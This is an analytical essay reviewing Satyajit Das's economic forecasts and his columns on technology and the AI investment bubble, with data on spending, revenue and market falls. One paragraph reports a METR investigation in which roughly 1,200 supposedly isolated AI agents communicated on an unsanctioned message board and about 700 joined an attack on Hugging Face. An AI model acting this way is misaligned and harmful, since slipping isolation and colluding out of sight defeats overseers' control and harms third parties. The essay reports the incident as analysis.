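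*The Financial Party Is Coming to an Abrupt End*, published in October 2022, drew parallels with the Great Depression, the technology bubble of 2000 and the mortgage crisis of 2008. The causes it gave included the end of cheap money, Chinese property, ageing, climate change, emerging-market debts and the euro. Das closed with Prince's line that parties weren't meant to last.

The 2022 column explains very clearly why higher interest rates reduce the value of an investment. An investment that pays $1 a year for ten years is worth $10 if interest rates are zero, but only about $8.11 at 4%, or 19% less. If the payments last 20 years, the fall is 32%. Higher rates therefore do the most harm to companies whose profits lie furthest in the future. The column's long list of causes is less useful, because something on it will nearly always go wrong, and a reader can't easily tell what would show the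 list to be mistaken.

Das's columns probably explain his place on Bloomberg's 2014 list better than his 2006 warning does, because Bloomberg's editors chose people for what they were doing at the time, not for past achievements. The original text, reprinted by The Edge Markets (2014), has only ten "Thinkers" among its 50 people, including Piketty and the investor Jack Bogle, so Penguin isn't quite right to say that Bloomberg named Das one of the "fifty most influential financial thinkers in the world". The editors described him as gloomy about China and about how central banks would withdraw their support without a crash, but said he "keeps his sense of humor anyway".

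### How the forecasts turned out

In January 2016 Das gave Kaul three scenarios for the world economy. The first was a strong recovery. The second was a "managed depression" like Japan's, with weak growth, low inflation and constant help from central banks. The third was "the mother of all crashes". He said only the second and third were likely.

World growth was between about 2.8% and 3.8% in each of the next four years, according to the IMF. The pandemic caused a deep recession in 2020, and growth then rebounded to 5.7% in 2021, according to World Bank figures quoted by the Reserve Bank of India. In 2023 and 2024 it was a little over 3%. This is slower than in the boom before 2008, so "sluggish" is fair, but it is well above the roughly 1% a year that Japan averaged after its bubble burst. Many others shared Das's outlook. Rogoff (2024), in *Debt Supercycle Versus Secular Stagnation*, wrote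 that few ideas had influenced economic policy more over the previous decade than the expectation of long stagnation in the advanced economies.

Das was right that China's growth would slow. He wrote in *China's credit-fired return to growth was no miracle and it won't last* in 2012 that a slowdown seemed inevitable, "with only the extent in question". Official growth fell from about 9.5% in 2011 to about 6% in 2019. He gave no figure of his own, but his March 2012 article cited a forecast from other analysts, such as Michael Pettis, of growth below 5% by the middle to end of the decade. China's official figures didn't show growth that low until the pandemic. Das also wrote that the property bubble was already unwinding, but prices rose for most of the next nine years, until large developers began to default in 2021.

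His boldest claim about China was that much of its growth was an illusion. He estimated that new lending had averaged 30% to 40% of output a year and that up to 20% to 25% of it might go bad, causing losses of 6% to 10% of output, enough to cancel most of the growth. These loss figures assume that the banks recover nothing on the bad loans. But a railway still exists after the borrower defaults on the loan that funded it, and building it did raise the country's output.

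Das wrote his forecast for Australia as a spoof cable from a Chinese envoy who wants to buy the country. In the second part of *Top Secret*, first published on 30 December 2011, the envoy warns that mining booms end suddenly, that houses are overvalued and that households owe 156% of their disposable income. He says a fall in commodity prices, a credit squeeze and a housing slump together would be "the perfect storm", and advises Beijing to wait for a lower price.

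The commodity part of Das's forecast came true, as iron ore fell from over $180 a tonne in 2011 to around $40 at the end of 2015. The rest did not, largely for reasons Das himself had given. He had pointed out that the central bank had room to cut its 4.25% interest rate and that a weaker currency would cushion a shock, and both happened. In *Is Australia's luck running out?* (2017), a column for Bloomberg, he acknowledged 26 years without a recession but said the record "flatters to deceive". Household debt had reached 194% of income by then, which increased the danger he had described, although borrowers had continued to carry the debt for almost six years.

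The inflation of 2021 to 2023 counts against Das, who had expected low inflation as part of a managed depression. *Inflation in the Time of Corona and War* puts American inflation at 1.2% in November 2020 and 6.3% in April 2022, and Durand, in *The End of Financial Hegemony*, gives more than 11% for the European Union in late 2022. Penguin praises Das in its note for describing "disinflation" accurately, but if he gets credit for the years of low inflation, he has to lose some for what followed. He had also called a recovery in which rising inflation reduced the burden of debt unlikely. On the IMF's figures, world debt fell from about 258% of output in 2020 to about 238% in 2022, although the rebound in growth also helped.

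His forecasts were more accurate once inflation had arrived. In October 2022 he wrote that inflation would ease over time but that interest rates were unlikely to fall back, and he doubted that central banks would cut them in 2023 without a crash. American inflation was below 3% by the end of 2023, and the Federal Reserve made no cuts until September 2024. Its rate was still above 4% at the end of that year. The financial trouble that followed was much smaller than the column suggested. Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, but the authorities contained the damage. American shares reached their low in the month the column appeared and were at a record high by January 2024.

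## Writing on technology and artificial intelligence, 2015 to 2026

In 2015, the year of *A Banquet of Consequences*, Das wrote a short essay for Edge, a website that put one question a year to scientists and writers. The question that year was about machines that think, and the prompt raised topics ranging from human extinction to civil rights for machines. Nearly 200 people replied, according to *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a summary by MIRI, a research institute concerned with smarter-than-human AI. In *What Does Thinking About Thinking Machines Tell Us About Human Beings?*, Das (2015) hardly discussed the machines. He thought the question revealed more about people, who he believed trust technology more than its record justifies.

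He argues first that technology often fails or backfires, and takes several examples from Australia. Scientists released the myxoma virus there in the 1950s to control rabbits. It greatly reduced their numbers until resistance spread, and resistance later robbed a second virus of much of its effect. Cane toads, introduced in 1935 to eat the insects that damaged sugar cane, left the insects alone and became a pest themselves. Antibiotics have produced resistant infections, which might kill 10 million people a year by 2050, according to a 2014 British study. His last example is economic models, the technology he knew best, which he says consistently underestimate risk, as the banks' value-at-risk figures had.

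Das then argues that people rarely understand a technology's long-term effects when they adopt it. Fossil fuels made the industrial revolution possible, but their emissions now threaten the climate. Theoretical physics led to nuclear weapons. Third, he claims that people ignore the moral and economic problems technology creates. His examples are weapons, including remotely controlled drones, and robots that replace workers whose wages would have bought the goods the robots make.

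Das illustrates the point about wages with a story about Walter Reuther, head of the American car workers' union. In the story, a company executive shows Reuther a new automatic plant in 1955 and asks how he will collect union dues from the robots. Reuther asks how the executive will get the robots to buy Fords. The story seems to come from Reuther himself, who told it in speeches in the 1950s about a visit to a Ford engine plant in Cleveland. His wording varied, so this version is probably polished. Many later versions attribute the executive's line to Henry Ford II, but Das sensibly does not.

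Reuther's point is sound but incomplete. Suppose a factory pays its workers 100 and they spend 90. Robots cut the wage bill to 40, of which the workers spend 36, and the owners gain 60. If the owners spend half of their gain, total spending falls from 90 to 66. But the owners might invest the rest, or competition might force them to cut prices, which would leave their customers with more to spend elsewhere. Recent American employment figures are mixed. In November 2026, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, possibly because of AI, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

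Das's examples are good reasons for caution, but he chose only failures, so they can't show how often technology fails. Antibiotics have saved a great many lives. Vaccination wiped out smallpox, which counts against his conclusion that humans are "too small, insignificant and inadequate" to fully succeed in anything.

Das also says that belief in an imminent singularity, the hypothetical moment when machines surpass human intelligence, is a matter of faith, like magic or organized religion. That description probably fits some believers. But anyone can check a prediction that machines will be able to do a particular thing by a particular date, just as they can check his forecasts about China.

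The essay's main weakness is that it doesn't explain how AI in particular would go wrong. Das also doesn't say how likely that is or what anyone should do about it. Other contributors were more specific. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist whose essay MIRI excerpted, described how AI might improve itself in a chain reaction. A system would have to run experiments, find useful patterns in the results, design better systems, and then give those systems the resources and freedom to do the same. He thought only the last step was dangerous, and that engineers could easily limit the resources.

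That last claim now looks too confident. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated a cybersecurity test and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Das's warning about unintended consequences fits this incident well, but it would fit almost any other too. Dietterich's version is more useful to an engineer because it identifies something to limit and can be proved wrong by events.

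### Impatient money

In *A Banquet of Consequences*, Das gave slower innovation as one of several reasons to expect weak growth. Three years later, in *Boom And Bust Technology*, a column for Forbes India, Das (2018) connected it to his older subject, how finance chooses what to fund. He pointed out that investors had lost heavily on canals, railways, telephones, cars and aircraft because they hadn't understood the technology and had expected too much from it. He thought the new danger was that investors seeking quick returns had replaced patient ones.

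Governments used to fill some of the gap. Pentagon money helped develop the internet, and a National Science Foundation grant helped start Google's search engine. But public funding for research had fallen in real terms in many countries, and Das thought scientists were responding by proposing safer projects. Companies that paid for research preferred work they could apply.

One of his examples of what this neglects is the theory of relativity, which satellite navigation depends on. Satellite clocks gain about 38 millionths of a second a day on clocks on the ground. Light travels more than 11 kilometers in that time, so the system would soon be useless if engineers didn't correct for the difference. Einstein published the general theory in 1915, 63 years before the first GPS satellite went up, which is longer than most investors would wait.

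AI doesn't fit this argument very well. Investors have shown some patience by funding years of losses at AI companies, and in 2026 those companies' models proved theorems in pure mathematics, the kind of research that Das expected corporate money to neglect. His point about railways has held up better. A railway can run for a century after its first shareholders have lost their money, so a technology can succeed and still be a terrible investment.

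### The bubble columns

By November 2025 Das was calling AI a bubble, meaning a rise in asset prices that the assets' later earnings cannot justify. In *Unbearable Lightness of the AI Bubble*, a column for the New Indian Express group, Das (2025) compared it with a cycle that the British banker Lord Overstone described in 1837, which runs from quiet through confidence, excitement and overtrading to "convulsion" and distress. According to the column's standfirst, the AI bubble is much bigger than the dot-com and sub-prime ones, and neither the technology nor the finances add up. The comparison of size is a little premature, because the size of a bubble depends on earnings that are not yet known.

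Das was most specific about the technology. Large language models, the programs behind most recent AI, learn from huge collections of text and images. Companies often gather this material without permission, which has led to lawsuits. The material is also incomplete and hard to clean, and Das thought this was why the models still failed at fairly simple factual tasks, however much computing power their makers added.

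Das also thought language models were good at interpolation and bad at extrapolation. A program trained on the prices of houses between 50 and 200 square meters can interpolate to estimate the price of one with 120. For a house of 2,000 square meters, it has to extrapolate, and the pattern it learned may not hold. If language models only fill in gaps between examples in their training data, they should do poorly at solving new problems and working alone in changing conditions. Das cited cognitive scientists who expected larger models to disappoint, and said the benchmarks were too inconclusive to prove progress.

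In July 2026 he turned to the stock market. *Déjà Vu All Over Again! Are Stock Markets Repeating Dot.com Mistakes?* (Das, 2026) was a longer version of *Techno-bubble blooms again in amnesia rush*, which the New Indian Express had run on 10 July. SpaceX's listing on 12 June and the AI listings expected to follow prompted the article. SpaceX raised $75 billion, more than any company before it, and ended its first day worth about $2.1 trillion, according to *Defying Gravity* (Singh, 2026).

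Das called SpaceX an "unwieldy conglomeration" of satellites, rockets, a social media service, a struggling AI business and plans for a moon base. He was less fair in describing its reuse of rockets as "a work in progress". SpaceX had been reusing the boosters of its main rocket for years, so the phrase better suits the much larger Starship. Early trading supported his doubts about the share price. The shares rose briefly from the offer price of $135 to above $200 and then fell steadily, according to Cellan-Jones in *Is 2026 going to turn out like 1999?*. Cellan-Jones thought the gradual fall was a healthier sign than the sudden panic he remembered from the dot-com years.

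The dot-com crash cost investors $5 trillion to $6 trillion, by Das's figures. It bankrupted start-ups such as Pets.com and Webvan and telecommunications companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing. Amazon and Microsoft survived, but their shares took years to recover. Das also writes that the Nasdaq, the American index with the most technology shares, fell by around 80% between March and October 2000. The size is about right, but the index reached its low in October 2002, two years later than he says. Columbia Journalism Review's *Thinking about the bubble* gives a fall of 76% over two and a half years. By the end of October 2000 the index had lost only about a third. An investor who trusted Das's date would expect a bubble to collapse within months, but the dot-com collapse lasted long enough for many people to buy back in too early.

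Yves Smith, who runs Naked Capitalism, had a different reservation in her introduction to the article. She agreed that AI valuations were far more extreme than those of the dot-com era, but she remembered the late 1990s as a mania, when professionals left secure jobs for internet start-ups and taxi drivers talked up their shares. She didn't see the same excitement in 2026. That may be because so much of the money now comes from a few very large companies and their lenders.

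Das has a book on the subject, *The Everything Bubble*, due in 2027. According to the author note above his article, it is a guide to speculation and "phantom wealth".

### Does the technology work?

Later progress has undermined Das's doubts about the technology, and some were already out of date when he published them. In July 2025, four months before his column, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

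The problems of 2026 were far harder. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 question about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (October 2026) described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The same month OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which sets limits on how well computers can approximate the answers to many hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson (October 2026) in *The Mathocalypse*. That is hard to describe as filling in gaps between old examples. Both proofs also exist in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so Das's complaint about inconclusive benchmarks doesn't apply to them.

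The evidence on AI working alone is nearly as strong. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR rated tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 the best models could complete about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. By November 2026 they could complete about half of the tasks that take up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set. A computer can check the answers to these tasks, which isn't true of much office work.

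Two studies support a weaker version of Das's argument. Kelly and colleagues (November 2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, so Das's claim that AI "consistently fails" at simple factual tasks is wrong. But the score fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and small changes in the question, which might be too low for a company that wanted to hand over thousands of routine decisions. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from its own research, and none met its standard for employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. This is close to what Das said about novelty, though it is surprising given the proofs from the same autumn.

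### Will investors get their money back?

Several people who worry about an AI bubble don't share Das's view of the technology. Weldon, in *Is the AI bubble about to go pop*, has no doubt that generative AI works. He worries that even very good AI can't earn enough, soon enough, to cover what companies are spending on it. The economist Raghuram Rajan, who warned about risk in the banks in 2005, a year before Das did, takes a similar position in BasisPoint Insight's *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania*. He finds AI's comments on his papers better than nearly all human ones, but he worries about the sector's borrowing.

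The spending is certainly enormous. Rastogi (2026), in *Dead Load*, added up what the four biggest spenders have promised to pay, including debts, orders for equipment, and leases on data centres that have yet to begin. The total rose from about $400 billion in 2023 to $3.1 trillion in 2026. He then divided it by the cash that each company's business brings in over a year:

| Company | Years of cash flow promised, end of 2023 | Years promised, November 2026 |
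|---|---|---|
| Meta | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| Alphabet | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Microsoft | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Amazon | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| All four | 1.2 | 4.6 |

None of the four is near default, as Rastogi acknowledges, because the payments fall due over many years and the companies are very profitable. That distinguishes them from Pets.com. But in the September quarter, only Microsoft could pay for its building out of cash flow. Amazon took in $42 billion and spent $77 billion. The other three now depend on investors to buy their bonds and shares, so a fall in share prices would make their building harder to fund.

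Rastogi also estimates that AI would have to bring in about $1.4 trillion a year. He bases this on the more than $700 billion that the four companies plan to spend in 2026, assuming that the businesses using the data centres need to keep half of their revenue as margin. He compares the estimate with the revenue of OpenAI, which he calls the largest company selling AI directly, at about $50 billion a year. Anthropic appears to have overtaken OpenAI, as *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) gives Anthropic revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, equivalent to $68 billion a year. Together the two companies bring in about a twelfth of the $1.4 trillion. Total AI revenue is higher because AI also earns money inside search, advertising and other products, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

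Anthropic's accounts give both sides of the argument some support. Its revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and its operating loss of $567 million was only about 3% of revenue, which very few dot-coms could have matched. But its quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and it has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, which is 13 years of revenue at the latest rate. It can probably pay if it keeps growing at anything like this speed, but if growth stops, it can't, and the companies that built data centres for it will have to find other tenants.

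Falling prices make this harder to judge. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. If competition passes all of that saving on to customers, a company selling the same quality of AI has to sell about 13 times as much each year to keep its revenue from falling. Customers gain a great deal, but investors could lose money even if the technology is excellent.

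Some of the demand may also be weaker than it looks. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) regards circular financing, in which a company funds its own customers, as the clearest warning sign. In September 2025 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to fill its data centres with millions of Nvidia's chips. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a customer that spends it all on the supplier's products, the supplier reports $10 billion of sales although no outsider has paid for anything. Das described much the same arrangement in 2006, when he wrote about banks lending to the hedge funds that were taking over the banks' own risks.

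Other arrangements would have fitted easily into his reference books. Meta moved its largest data-centre project, in Louisiana, into a joint venture mostly owned by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl. The venture sold $27 billion of bonds. Meta is leasing the site for an initial four years but has guaranteed the venture's value for 16, so it keeps much of the risk even though the bonds don't appear in its own accounts. The Bank of England was referring to arrangements like this in late November 2026 when it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026), the Bank said the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, and that trouble in one part of the system was now more likely to spread. This is the best support Das's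 view of AI has received, and it concerns finance, which has always been his strongest subject.

Share prices had already fallen by then. On 5 November the main index of American chip shares lost 12.25%, its worst day since March 2020, which left it more than a third below its June peak. Rastogi thinks the pressure came from within the boom, because promises had exceeded the available cash, but there were other causes. In a photo caption, the Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) attributed a record points fall on Taiwan's stock exchange to uncertainty about American policy on data centres after the midterm elections.

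Nvidia's fall is harder still to interpret. Kaul (2026), in *Jensen Huang, the Pied Piper of AI, is back*, calculates that the shares lost 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, or about $2.75 trillion. That is roughly half of what Das says the whole dot-com crash cost, though today's dollars buy much less. But Nvidia's chief executive had resigned during those weeks, and when the company reinstated him on 23 November, the shares rose 31.5% in a day. At least part of the fall therefore had little to do with whether AI is profitable. The rebound does not prove that the worst is over either, since the Nasdaq rallied more than 40% twice in 2001 and early 2002 before it reached its low.
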